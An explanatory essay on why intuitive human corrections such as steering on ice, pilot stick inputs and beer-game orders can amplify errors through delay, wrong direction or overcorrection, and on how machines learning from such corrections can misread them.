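# When intuitive human corrections make things worse, and how machines should learn from them

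## What a correction is, and how a sensible one can do harm

A correction is a human input meant to change what a system is doing. A driver turns the wheel of a car that is steering itself, a technician pushes a robot arm towards the right hole, or an engineer training an AI model penalises an answer she does not want to see again. Most corrections help, but in some systems the intuitive correction makes the error grow. Control engineers know this problem from oscillating aircraft and skidding cars. It takes a newer form when robots and AI models are trained on human feedback, because the correction also becomes training data, and the machine can learn its supervisors' mistake along with their intentions.

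### A car sliding on ice

A car is driving itself round a left-hand bend when it hits a patch of ice. The rear tyres lose grip and the tail swings out to the right, so the nose points too far into the bend. The automation turns the front wheels to the right, away from the bend, and keeps some power on instead of braking. To the person in the driver's seat, the car seems to be steering off the road, so they grab the wheel and turn it left to follow the bend. The tail swings out further and the car spins.

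The driver has made a takeover, a correction in which the person temporarily replaces the machine's control with their own. The driver is invented, but rally drivers use the manoeuvre, and Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, trained a controller to do something like it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The controller first learned to race, and began drifting because it was fast. The researchers then retrained it to bring an out-of-control car back to its path. In simulations from 294 out-of-control starting states, it recovered the car nearly three times as often as a standard path-following controller. On a car one tenth of full size, it recovered from one hard starting state half the time, while the path-following controller never recovered from that state.

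Cars on sale do not do this. Their electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a slide from developing, which Ilie and colleagues point out is a different job from ending one. The driver in the example also had a fair reason to worry, since the machine succeeds half the time from a bad position. Whether the takeover did harm depends on what the car would have done without it, which the driver never sees.

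### The loop the driver joins

When the driver takes the wheel, they enter a feedback loop in which they see an error, act on it, see the result and act again. The outcome depends partly on the dynamics, the rules by which the car's state changes in response to inputs. It also depends on the driver's gain, which is how strongly they respond to an error of a given size. A driver with a high gain turns the wheel a long way for a small drift.

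Nerves take time to carry signals, and the senses are noisy. *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances* sets out a theory in which the brain compensates by combining what it senses with a prediction of what the vehicle should be doing. The prediction comes from an internal model, which Cole (2017), in *Occupant-vehicle dynamics and the role of the internal model*, defines as the driver's or passenger's understanding of the vehicle dynamics. More broadly, an internal model is a person's beliefs, often unspoken, about how any system responds to their actions. The steering experiments in *Internal models in active self-motion estimation* give some evidence that drivers have internal models, because participants took account of how predictably the steering was changing. Participants may have kept relearning how far a turn of the wheel would move them, but the results are also consistent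 with learning this once and then tracking only how reliable it was.

A correction is sensible if it suits the person's internal model, meaning their beliefs about how the system responds to their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposed that an action that looks poor in the real world may be close to the best one under those beliefs, and gave skidding on an icy road as one example. The driver who turned left chose well given how they expected the car to respond.

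### Late, in the wrong direction, or too large

A correction can fail in three ways, and a little arithmetic keeps them apart. Let the error be the number of degrees by which the car points the wrong way, with a minus sign when it points wrong on the other side. Suppose that at each step the person changes the error by a fixed multiple, c, of the error they saw:

new error = old error − c × error seen

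The number c lumps together the person's gain and the car's response to the wheel.

| Correction | c | Delay | Error at each step, in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.2 | none | 10, −2, 0.4, −0.1 |
| Late | 1.2 | one step | 10, 10, −2, −14, −12, 5, 19 |
| Wrong direction | −0.5 | none | 10, 15, 22.5, 34 |
| Too large | 2.5 | none | 10, −15, 22.5, −34 |

The sound corrector and the late one have the same c, but the late one responds to the error of a moment ago, and this delay alone turns a quick recovery into a widening swing. In the wrong-direction case, c is negative, so an input that the person believes will shrink the error adds to it. The too-large case is an overcorrection, in which the person corrects in a sensible direction but by too much or for too long.

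A real car is far more complicated, but even this toy version shows how hard it is for the driver to tell the faults apart. A swing from side to side may come from correcting too late or too much. Smaller corrections fix both, but a delay requires them to be smaller still. With no delay, the error dies away for any c between 0 and 2, and with a delay of one step, only for c between 0 and 1. When the corrections go in the wrong direction, making them smaller only slows the error's growth. A driver who sees the error growing may want to correct harder, which makes it grow faster.

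A correction on the icy bend can have any of the three faults. The driver may turn left, which is the wrong direction. A driver who has heard of countersteering, or steering away from the bend, may turn too far right and make the tail whip back the other way. Or they may turn right by the proper amount but too late, just after the tail has started to come back by itself, and destabilize the car with a movement that would have saved it a moment earlier.

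In *Run-Off-Road Crashes*, Liu and Ye (2011) analysed American crashes that researchers had examined at the scene between 2005 and 2007. Among passenger vehicles that left the road in single-vehicle crashes, the investigators recorded "overcompensation" as the critical reason in 13.6 percent and "poor directional control" in another 12 percent. Liu and Ye warn against reading a critical reason as the cause, because it is often the last failure in a chain. A driver who overcompensated may, for example, have been going too fast beforehand. Overcorrection is therefore common just before a car leaves the road, but we can't tell from these figures how many of those cars better steering would have kept on it.

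### Why experience teaches the wrong lesson

Drivers correct their steering thousands of times, and the corrections nearly always work, which leaves drivers unprepared for conditions in which the same corrections fail. The American road-safety agency, NHTSA, explained the problem in its 2007 rule making stability control compulsory, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*. The agency wrote that all of an average driver's experience is in the car's "linear range", where a given movement of the wheel produces a proportional change of heading with very little lag. Above about half a g of sideways acceleration on a dry road, the proportion changes and the lag can lengthen. The steering drivers are used to is then no longer correct, and the agency thought average drivers were unlikely to countersteer in a panic.

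Liebemann, Meder and colleagues at the supplier Bosch make the same point using the side-slip angle, the angle between where a car points and where it is going. In *Safety and Performance Enhancement*, they report that everyday driving rarely takes this angle past about 2 degrees. Steering loses its effect near 12 degrees on dry asphalt, but near 2 on polished ice. A car on dry asphalt can therefore go about ten degrees beyond what its driver is used to before steering stops working, while a car on ice has almost no such margin. They also cite research finding that average drivers cannot judge a road's friction, so drivers cannot tell which of these conditions they are in.

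More ordinary practice does not help, because it strengthens the habit without providing any information about the other range. Laboratory work on arm movements shows the same effect on a smaller scale. As *A Very Fast Time Scale of Human Motor Adaptation* describes, people who reach for a target while a machine pushes their hand off course learn to reach straight again within tens to hundreds of attempts. When the machine stops pushing, they still make the correction they learned, so their hand veers the opposite way, an after-effect that mirrors their first error.

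The experiment reported there also gives some reason for optimism, because people facing unpredictable pushes began to adjust their responses to the force while still moving. A driver may be able to adapt to ice in mid-slide too. But laboratory volunteers meet the push repeatedly and lose nothing by a bad reach, while a driver may skid only once in several winters and be frightened throughout. Liebemann and colleagues argued that stability control has to cope with panic reactions and exaggerated steering.

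### What a machine makes of a correction

Suppose the car records the takeover and learns from it by changing its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. There are three common ways to interpret the takeover.

The machine can treat the correction as an action to copy, which is imitation learning, and learn to steer into the bend when the tail slides out. It can treat the takeover as a sign of disapproval and learn to avoid whatever it was doing when the driver stepped in, which here was the recovery. Or it can treat the correction as evidence of the driver's goal, which is reward inference. This method could at least correctly infer that the driver wanted to stay on the road. But if the machine assumes that drivers know how cars behave on ice, it would probably infer that this driver wanted to spin, because the driver's steering made the car spin.

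A more cautious version of the goal reading treats the correction as a comparison. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people and assumed only that each person preferred the corrected behaviour to what the robot was about to do, not that it was ideal. That seems a safe assumption for a robot arm moving blocks, but it also fails on the ice. The driver expected to get round the bend by correcting the machine, and to crash otherwise. Both expectations were wrong, and a driver who knew the real outcomes would have left the wheel alone.

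Corrections need careful interpretation even when people are calm and the task is slow. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a correction as two acts, deciding to step in and then changing the behaviour, and either can mislead. In the study, 120 participants watched a robot arm put shaped blocks into matching holes and could push the arm whenever they liked. Many waited until it had almost finished. In earlier work, the same group found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent.

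*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. When people stepped in, the robot's progress had stalled for a while, but its immediate action was about as good as at other times. The corrections scored worse than people's demonstrations of the task, judged by the value estimates of a policy trained as a yardstick. The sample is small, but stalled progress is a worrying trigger for the car on ice, where a recovery looks like no progress in its first second. Some disagreements involved no mistake by anybody. For example, a person might steer the robot towards grasping an object from one side when the finished policy did well from the other.

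A bad correction can therefore do two separate harms. The immediate harm is to the system and anyone in it, and it ends when the car stops spinning. The lasting harm is to what the machine learns, and it affects every car that runs the updated policy. Either can occur alone. A clumsy push on a robot arm may break nothing and still teach the arm a bad habit, while a car that does not learn can spin without affecting any policy. Luck can also hide a bad correction. If the ice runs out and the car straightens in spite of the driver, the log shows a takeover followed by a safe outcome.

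Collecting more corrections may not repair the lasting harm. If a thousand drivers all turn left for the same reason, their average is still a left turn. Reddy and colleagues showed in a simulated grid world that a standard reward-inference method failed to recover what the user wanted when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but succeeded once it had an estimate of those beliefs. The failing version was a misspecified model, meaning that its assumptions excluded the truth.

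### Questions for the designer

Anyone building or judging a system that learns from corrections can ask five questions about it. The order matters because each answer narrows the possible answers to the next question.

1. **Do these dynamics mislead people?** The signs to look for are a delay between input and result, a response that starts off in the opposite direction, and an operating range that users almost never visit. Where none of these is present, the machine can take corrections more or less at face value.

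2. **Can anyone check the result of a correction?** For the sliding car somebody can, afterwards, by running the recorded slide through a simulator with and without the takeover. Ilie and colleagues count a car as recovered only when seven quantities fall within set limits, among them its side-slip angle, its rate of rotation and its distance from the path. A supervisor who penalises an AI model's answer on a subject she does not know may have no such test.

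3. **How should the machine read the correction?** The less anyone can check results, the more rests on the choice between copying the action, avoiding what provoked it and inferring a goal, and on what the machine assumes about the person's beliefs.

4. **Who has control in the meantime?** Learning can wait until the car is parked. The wheel cannot, and somebody has to hold it while the machine and the driver disagree.

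5. **Can the designer change the person or the controls?** Training might give drivers a better internal model. Stability control works from the other side: NHTSA argued that it makes the steering people learned in ordinary driving the correct steering in an emergency.

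## Corrections that arrive late and feed an oscillation

In the table of steering errors, delaying a sound correction by one step was enough to produce a widening swing. Following such a swing step by step shows where its energy comes from.

### The arithmetic of delay

Call the error y, and let K be the strength of the correction, which that table called c. With the one-step delay, the rule is:

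y(next) = y(now) − K × y(one step earlier)

Starting from two errors of 1, three values of K give three different outcomes.

| K | Error at each step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.13, 0, 0.06 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1.2 | 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, 1.29, −1.01 |

In the row for K = 1.2, the error at the third entry is −0.2, so it is almost gone and has just changed sign. But the person is still responding to the error of 1 from a step earlier, so they push by another 1.2 in the negative direction and the error becomes −1.4. That push would have helped one step sooner, but now it points the same way as the error and adds to the oscillation, much as pushing a playground swing in the direction it is moving adds energy.

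The person with K = 0.5 makes the same mistake. Their error reaches zero at the fourth entry, and they push it past zero to −0.25. But their mistimed pushes are small and add less to the swing than their well-timed ones remove.

The oscillation stops dying out when K reaches 1, the limit already given for c. If the error is multiplied by the same number r at every step, the equation becomes r² = r − K. When K is above ¼, the two solutions are complex numbers, so the error oscillates. The solutions are equal in size and their product is K, so each has size √K, and the oscillation grows or shrinks by that factor at each step. The factor is about 0.71 for K = 0.5 and about 1.10 for K = 1.2, while at K = 1 the oscillation stays the same size. When K is below ¼, the error dies away without oscillating.

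Pilots and drivers correct more or less continuously, so in a better model the error changes at a rate of −K times its value τ seconds ago. K is now a gain per second, so at a gain of 2, an error of one degree produces a correction of two degrees per second. The error settles only if K × τ is less than π/2.

That limit is the point at which a steady swing can sustain itself. A swinging quantity falls fastest a quarter of a cycle after its peak, and the delayed correction pushes it down hardest τ seconds after the peak. The correction therefore sustains the swing if τ is a quarter of a cycle and K equals the swing's frequency in radians per second, ω. A quarter-cycle delay means ωτ = π/2, and because K = ω, Kτ = π/2.

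With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the gain can be at most about 5.2 per second, and at that limit the error oscillates once every 1.2 seconds. Doubling the delay halves the maximum gain. To avoid overshoot with a 0.3-second delay, a person has to keep the gain to about 1.2 per second. Whether a gain is safe therefore depends on the delay, and a person who has found a comfortable gain can lose control if the delay grows, even if they keep correcting in the same way.

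### When the pilot is half of the oscillation

A pilot-induced oscillation, or PIO, is an unwanted oscillation sustained by the interaction between a pilot's inputs and the aircraft's response. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, identifies a PIO by three signs: the aircraft oscillates, the pilot's input is about 180 degrees out of phase with some part of the aircraft's motion, and the oscillation is large enough that the pilot notices it and performs the task worse.

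Phase lag is how far a response trails an oscillation, measured in degrees of a cycle, so 180 degrees is half a cycle. At that lag, the pilot pushes hardest on the stick when the nose is highest. Although this looks like good flying, the nose reaches its lowest point half a cycle later, when the pilot is already pulling back to raise it. Half of the lag comes from ordinary flight dynamics, because the stick mainly sets how fast the nose turns, and in a steady swing the nose's angle trails its turning speed by 90 degrees. Delay has to add only the other 90 degrees, as in the continuous model above.

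Most pilots have experienced a mild oscillation of this kind. The National Research Council's report *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) mentions 15 oscillations in the 1960 tests of the Saab J-35 fighter, seven of them on a pilot's first flight in the aircraft. Practice cures mild oscillations, but severe ones can happen to very experienced pilots, often when a task suddenly requires more precision.

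The committee sorted PIOs into three categories, which follow the aircraft's dynamics:

- **Category I:** the aircraft responds in proportion to the stick throughout, and the usual faults are too much lag or too sensitive a control.
- **Category II:** the aircraft is nearly as regular, except that a control surface reaches a limit on its speed or its travel.
- **Category III:** the dynamics themselves change during the event, for example because the flight computer switches mode.

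The committee put the typical margin for pilots doing precise work at a factor of about 1.5, so a 50 percent rise in the combined gain of pilot and aircraft is enough to bring them to the edge of instability.

### Lag that appears without warning

Klyde calls Category II the most common kind of severe PIO, and its main cause is the limited speed of the actuator, the device that moves a control surface. The surface follows small stick movements almost at once, but when large, quick movements demand more than the actuator's top speed, it falls behind and keeps moving in the old direction after the pilot has reversed the stick. In a worked example in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, Klyde and Mitchell found that this saturation raised an actuator's delay from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds.

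In a fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, the pilot may not be able to tell when an actuator is at its limit, because the stick may feel no different. The pilot notices only that the aircraft has become sluggish, and the natural response is to move the stick further, which adds to the lag.

The first flight of the X-15, an American rocket aircraft, is the classic case. Scott Crossfield glided it down without power on 8 June 1959. The pitch damper, an automatic device that resists nodding, had failed before launch, and Crossfield was using a sensitive side stick. As he levelled out to land, the aircraft began to pitch, and its angle to the oncoming air swung by as much as 5 degrees either way. Trying to subdue the motion, he repeatedly moved the horizontal tail at its maximum rate of 15 degrees per second. He landed safely, with some luck,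 because the wheels and skids met the ground at the bottom of a swing. The flight records are in a NASA report by Matranga (1961), *Analysis of X-15 Landing Approach and Flare Characteristics*.

Crossfield believed at the time that the aircraft was unstable, but later simulations showed that the oscillation could only have been pilot-induced. The engineers raised the tail's top speed to 25 degrees per second, switched to a less sensitive centre stick and stopped launching without a working pitch damper. They made these changes together, so nobody could tell from the next flights which one mattered most. On a later flight, a pilot using the centre stick and the faster tail landed with every damper switched off and had no such oscillation, so the missing damper was not enough to cause the trouble by itself.

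Klyde and Mitchell's reanalysis points to the actuator. Standard criteria that ignore its speed limit rate the X-15 as not susceptible to PIO. They also predict that pilot and aircraft would oscillate at 5.31 radians per second, while the flight record shows about 3.3. The extra lag from an actuator that is at its limit throughout the cycle is roughly

extra lag = arccos(π × top speed ÷ (2 × amplitude × frequency))

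By this formula, with the X-15 tail's top speed of 15 degrees per second and the observed frequency, commands that swing the tail 7 degrees either way add almost no lag. Swings of 9 degrees add about 38 degrees of lag, and swings of 15 degrees add about 62. Test pilots call a change like this a cliff, because the aircraft may handle well until just before it.

Testing in gradual steps can miss a sudden loss of control. The National Research Council describes a team that tested whether an F-14 could refuel in flight on a backup system that cut the tail's top speed of movement from 35 to 10 degrees per second. They approached the tanker in stages, and the aircraft handled very well to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. On contact it pitched so violently that it was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees before the probe came free. Data from a similar event on a later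 flight showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds, when he stopped holding formation on the tanker and started aiming at the basket, which required precision in inches instead of feet. The staged approach hadn't exposed the problem because the pilot's gain jumped only at the end.

### Letting go, and when it is no help

Gain and delay together cause the oscillation, so a pilot who can't shorten the delay can still lower the gain. Letting go of the stick reduces the gain to zero, and the National Research Council describes this as the usual first remedy for mild oscillations.

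In January 1960 a T-38 training jet began to oscillate slightly because of a fault in the interaction between the aircraft and its automatic stabiliser. The National Research Council reproduces the recording, which shows no force on the stick at this stage. The pilot switched the stabiliser off, which was a reasonable response to the fault, but then tried to steady the aircraft by hand, and a severe oscillation began. Within a cycle or so the aircraft was swinging through 5 g either way, and then through 8 g, close to its design limits. It recovered when the pilot stopped trying to control it.

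Letting go of the stick works only if the aircraft is stable by itself and has enough room to settle. On 25 April 1992 the pilot of a YF-22, a prototype fighter, was making a second low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base. When he raised the landing gear, the flight computer changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. He was only about 40 feet up, so he had little time. The aircraft pitched up and down four or five times, about once every 1.5 seconds, and hit the runway. He got out safely, but the aircraft was a write-off.

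The flight recording shows the tail moving at its speed limit of 60 degrees per second for almost the whole event. Investigators found no malfunction. The designers had never analysed the control settings for low, slow flight with the engine nozzles steering, and the test team had left nozzle steering on at low altitude against its own procedures. Klyde quotes the pilot, Thomas Morgenfeld, as saying later, "I thought something had broken". Like Crossfield, he was part of the control loop and mistook the oscillation for a fault in the machine. The accident reviewers could not reproduce the oscillation with pilots in a simulator, which is one reason to be wary when simulator tests show no problem.

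The delay can grow during a flight, as it did in a Swedish JAS 39 fighter at a public display in Stockholm. The pilot rolled sharply to level the wings and drove the control surfaces to their limits. According to the National Research Council, the effective delay between the stick and the pitching response rose from under 100 milliseconds to around 800, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. In the simple continuous model, an increase of that size cuts the highest stable gain from about 16 per second to about 2. A pilot who kept flying at a gain of 5 would go from comfortably stable to badly unstable.

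### From pilot error to coupling

American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, crashed in New York shortly after take-off on 12 November 2001, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The aircraft had flown into another plane's turbulent wake, and in the next few seconds it yawed from side to side until its vertical stabiliser, the upright fin that carries the rudder, came off.

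The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2004), found that the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs" had loaded the fin beyond its ultimate design strength. It named the design of the A300-600's rudder system and parts of the airline's upset training programme as contributing factors. A trade report, AIN's *Airbus, airline react to NTSB findings* (2007), opened with the blame falling on the airline and the copilot, but also mentioned the board's finding that the rudder controls had a "high sensitivity". The NTSB also suggested that simple screen displays might suit awareness training better than more elaborate simulators, with less risk of teaching something false.

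The board's statement of cause does not call the event a PIO, and delay may not fully explain the pedal inputs. But the statement does describe those inputs as "unnecessary". The loads that broke the fin came from the pilot's reaction to the wake, and a more sensitive control produces a larger response to the same foot movement.

By then, engineers had begun to drop terms that blamed the pilot. The National Research Council committee preferred "aircraft-pilot coupling" to "pilot-induced oscillation", partly to cover events that do not oscillate and partly because "induced" presumes that the pilot is at fault. It thought most severe events came from deficiencies in the aircraft's design that misled the pilot. Pilots had been blamed because the oscillation happens only when a pilot tries to control the aircraft, which would usually be stable if left to its flight computer. Investigators can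 also often find, afterwards, a sequence of inputs that would have avoided the accident, but the committee argued that a pilot typically can't work out that sequence and carry it out in real time.

A 1997 experiment supports this argument more strongly than any single crash can. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School ran the project, called HAVE LIMITS, which Klyde and Mitchell report. Three pilots flew an NT-33A, an aircraft whose handling engineers could alter in flight, with three sets of dynamics and seven actuator speed limits. With one set, the simulated airframe handled well without help from the computer, and nobody reported a PIO even when the actuators were limited to 10 degrees per second. Another set felt much the same at full actuator speed, but the computer was stabilising a very unstable airframe. With that set, every reduction in actuator speed produced at least one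 growing oscillation. The same pilots flew throughout, so the difference came from the aircraft.

But pilots also differ in how hard they correct. When seven pilots flew the unstable design in a ground simulator with a rate limit of 20 degrees per second, six lost control in a growing oscillation. The seventh flew it twice and never reached the limit, because he corrected more gently than the others. Klyde and Mitchell point out that if he had been the manufacturer's chief test pilot, the company might have built it. Anyone judging a system by how well people can correct it should therefore test it with people who have different habits, including some who correct hard.

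### Detecting the oscillation and reducing the lag

Software can look for the signature of a PIO in flight. One method, the real-time oscillation verifier or ROVER, raises an alarm when four measurements pass their thresholds together. Miranda and Bidinotto (2025), in *A Method for PIO Suppression in Aircraft with Fly-By-Wire Controls*, used these:

| Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Speed of the nose's pitching | at least 6 degrees per second |
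| Frequency of that motion | 0.85 to 10 radians per second |
| Size of the pilot's input, peak to peak | at least 1.0 |
| Phase difference between input and response | at least 80 degrees |

The phase threshold is probably 80 degrees and not 180 because pitching speed runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of pitch angle.

When the alarm came on, the system changed the simulated aircraft over 1.5 seconds to a version less prone to PIO, then changed it back when the alarm stopped. Ten volunteers who had never flown tracked a moving line on a simulator, five times with the system and five times without, in random order. They spent less time in PIO with the system on. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the detector that triggered the change was also used to measure whether it worked, and no trained pilots took part. ROVER also can't raise an alarm until an oscillation has started.

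Klyde tested a different detector, which tracks the power of the pilot's stick input and how far the aircraft lags behind it at the same frequency. The detector agreed with test pilots' ratings in 23 of 26 flight cases. After a closer look at the other three, Klyde concluded that it had worked as intended in those too. That may be right, but 23 of 26 is the safer figure to use for a new aircraft.

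The most direct fix is to remove the delay. After a Boeing 777 pitched repeatedly during a test landing in 1994, engineers changed the control software to eliminate a lag that appeared when the pilot reversed a large input. They also adjusted the speedbrakes, whose sudden deployment had caused the first pitching movement.

When an actuator can't move any faster, a filter can make it reverse sooner. A control surface at its speed limit normally keeps moving the same way until it meets the returning command. A filter that the US Navy developed in the 1980s reverses the surface when it is at its speed limit and moving the opposite way from the command. The surface then travels less far, but its movement is better timed. Versions of the Navy filter were sensitive to noise and could drift away from the true command. Saab's filter for the JAS 39 sends part of the signal around the limiter and reverses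 the surface almost immediately, but adds a little delay. It passed simulator and flight tests and went into the production aircraft. The German aerospace centre, DLR, demonstrated another approach in flight, shrinking the pilot's command just enough for the actuator to keep up.

Other systems lower the pilot's gain. After a PIO during a Space Shuttle landing test in 1977, NASA built a filter that reduced the effect of the stick when the pilot's inputs suggested a PIO. Klyde and Mitchell found no published report of a pitch PIO on the Shuttle after that. The filter can't fully explain the absence of reports, because engineers later removed it after making other changes to the controls.

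When the control surface falls too far behind the stick, Klyde's own system, flown on a modified Learjet, reduces the pilot's command and makes the stick push back, so that the pilot can feel a limit that fly-by-wire had hidden. Two test pilots making precise landings in rough air got the performance they wanted from the combination, with no PIO tendency over repeated attempts. A third flew on a calm day with smoother inputs, and for him most of the benefit came from the reduced command.

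Klyde and Mitchell regard such filters as patches on a deficient design. That seems fair, although a patch may be the only option once the aircraft has been built.

### The same oscillation over weeks

The same arithmetic applies when the delay is long. Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied the problem with the beer distribution game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship what they can to the customer below them and decide how much to order from the supplier above or, at the factory, how much to brew. Orders and deliveries both take time to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week, and the team tries to keep its total cost down. Customer demand changes only once, rising from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week.

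It is enough to produce large swings in orders and stock. Shortages spread up the chain, orders surge, and then far too much beer arrives. Teams' costs averaged about $2,000, roughly ten times what they would have been with the best version of a simple ordering rule.

Sterman fitted an ordering rule to the players' decisions and traced much of the failure to their accounting, on average, for only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a shop wants 12 cases in stock and has 4, and deliveries take four weeks. The manager orders 8 to fill the gap. A week later the shelf looks the same, so they order another 8, and they do the same twice more before the first delivery arrives. Each order matches the shortage the manager can see, but together they add up to 32 cases for a gap of 8.

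The bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more the further they are from the customer, can occur even when a jump in demand doesn't take the players by surprise. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) still found the effect in a version of the game where everybody knew the distribution of demand and the usual operational reasons for uneven ordering were absent. Neglected orders may still not be the only cause, since a player who understands the customers perfectly may have doubts about the other three players.

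Sterman's players tended to blame the customers, and many assumed that demand had swung up and down, when it had risen once and stayed there. Crossfield had made a similar inference about the X-15. Unlike a pilot, the players could have kept track of the orders still on their way and subtracted them before ordering again. Anyone correcting a slow system can do the same by listing the changes they have already made and the date by which each should have taken effect.

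## Corrections that push in the wrong direction

In a skid or a stall, a person's instinctive correction can be wrong however quickly they make it, because the car or aircraft has left the range in which that correction works. This differs from a late correction, which would have helped if the person had made it sooner.

### How a tyre runs out of grip

A tyre pushes a car sideways only when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. Engineers call the angle between the two directions the slip angle. Up to a point, a larger slip angle produces more sideways force, so turning the wheel further makes the car turn more sharply. Beyond that point the tyre is saturated, and the force levels off and usually falls.

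Braking draws on the same grip. Roughly, the forces on a tyre have to satisfy

(braking force)² + (sideways force)² ≤ (friction coefficient × load on the tyre)²

A tyre that uses 80 percent of its grip for cornering has 60 percent left for braking, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If it uses all its grip for cornering, any braking takes away some of the sideways force that keeps the car in the bend. Braking also shifts weight forward, which reduces the rear tyres' grip.

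When the front tyres reach their grip limit before the rear tyres, the car understeers. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) defines this as turning more slowly than desired. The driver sees the car running wide and turns the wheel further, but the front tyres are already past the angle at which they grip best, so the extra steering doesn't help. Easing the wheel back a little and slowing gently can restore grip, although it feels like steering off the road.

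On slippery roads, drivers may get no physical warning that they are about to lose grip. In the steering model in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023), the driver's comfort with sideways acceleration limits steering more than road friction does, until the friction coefficient drops to about 0.285. Below that, friction is the tighter limit, so a driver can run out of grip before the sideways acceleration becomes uncomfortable.

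### Catching a sliding tail

When the rear tyres saturate, the car oversteers, turning faster than the driver wants. In a left-hand bend, all four tyres push the car to the left. The front tyres push ahead of the car's centre of mass and swing the nose left, while the rear tyres push behind it and swing the nose right. In a steady bend these effects cancel. If the rear tyres lose grip, the front tyres' effect is stronger and the nose swings further left.

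Turning the steering wheel can't restore the rear tyres' grip directly, so the driver has to reduce the push at the front until the two ends balance again. This requires steering right by more than most people would guess. Suppose the driver has turned the front wheels 3 degrees left when the tail slides out and the car rotates 8 degrees further into the bend. The rotation adds about 8 degrees to the front wheels' slip angle, even though the driver hasn't moved the steering wheel. The driver has to turn the front wheels from 3 degrees left to 5 degrees right to restore the original slip angle, and further right to stop the rotation.

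The automatic countersteering system in *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) is based on the same reasoning. When the rear slip angle of a driverless racing car gets too large, the system overrides the steering command and reduces the angle of the front wheels. Its designers generally prefer this to braking because it slows the car less.

The countersteer becomes dangerous as the tail comes back into line, because the front wheels that were following the slide now point into a sharp right turn. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, five degrees of right steering corresponds to a bend with a radius of about 31 metres. Following that bend at 72 km/h would take about 1.3 g of sideways acceleration, more than ordinary tyres can provide even on dry asphalt. The car is also still rotating to the right from the recovery, so the tail swings out on the other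 side. To prevent this second skid, the driver has to start straightening the wheel before the car is straight.

The usual advice, "steer into the skid", is ambiguous. In this example it means turning right, the way the tail is sliding. But a driver who thinks of the skid as the nose swinging left may turn left and speed up the spin. "Point the front wheels where you want the car to go" is clearer, though it still leaves out when to stop correcting.

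### What drivers do at the edge of the road

Crash investigations give some idea of what drivers do when they have no time to recall advice. In *Analysis of Fatal Run Off the Road Crashes Involving Overcorrection*, Spainhour and Mishra studied 579 fatal crashes on Florida state roads, almost all from 2000, in which a vehicle had left its lane and run onto the shoulder or beyond. They used detailed homicide investigations because an ordinary police report may not record that the car left the road before it crashed somewhere else.

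The investigations recorded an overcorrection in 156 of the crashes, or 27 percent. About 36 percent of these vehicles crossed the whole road and left it on the far side. Another 33 percent returned to the road and then ran off the same side again, often while rotating and at risk of rolling over. About 29 percent returned to the road and hit another vehicle. Most of those collisions were with traffic going the same way, but 37 percent were with oncoming vehicles.

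An investigator can show that a car left the road, returned and crashed, but cannot recover exactly how far the driver turned the wheel. Spainhour and Mishra therefore avoided the word "oversteering" and said that nobody could prove from the outcome that the driver had steered more than necessary. The label "overcorrection" still suggests excess, so a designer should not treat it as a measurement of the driver's input.

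Alcohol, drugs or fatigue was the main contributing factor in about half of the overcorrection crashes. The national data that Liu and Ye analysed fit this pattern. Performance errors, the category that includes overcompensation, made up 28 percent of all critical reasons for single-vehicle run-off-road crashes, but 47 percent of the driver-related reasons when the driver had been drinking. Sober, alert drivers may therefore overcorrect less often.

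The road edge can also provoke a large correction. *Vehicle Road Runoff* (Black, Wagner and colleagues, 2008) describes a car whose wheels have dropped off the asphalt onto a lower, softer shoulder. The driver steers gently back, but the side of the tyre catches on the lip and the car does not respond. The driver keeps turning further until the tyre suddenly climbs the lip. By then the front wheels are at a large angle, so the car darts across the road.

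In their simulation at 72 km/h, a car with its steering wheel turned 90 degrees crossed the centre line, three metres away, in less than a second. They write that a surprised driver typically reacts late and too strongly. This is plausible, but they simulated the car and did not measure drivers' reactions. They advise slowing almost to a stop before climbing back onto the road.

Rumble strips, the grooves that make a car shake and roar when it drifts onto the shoulder, might also startle drivers into overcorrecting. In the Florida data, drivers overcorrected in 38 percent of the 92 crashes at places with strips and 25 percent of the 487 at places without them. The gap was wider on roads with a 70 mph limit (41 percent with strips, 23 percent without) but reversed on roads with limits of 55 to 65 mph (29 percent with, 36 percent without). The association between strips and overcorrection had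 a p-value of 0.056 in the full statistical model, so it is suggestive at best.

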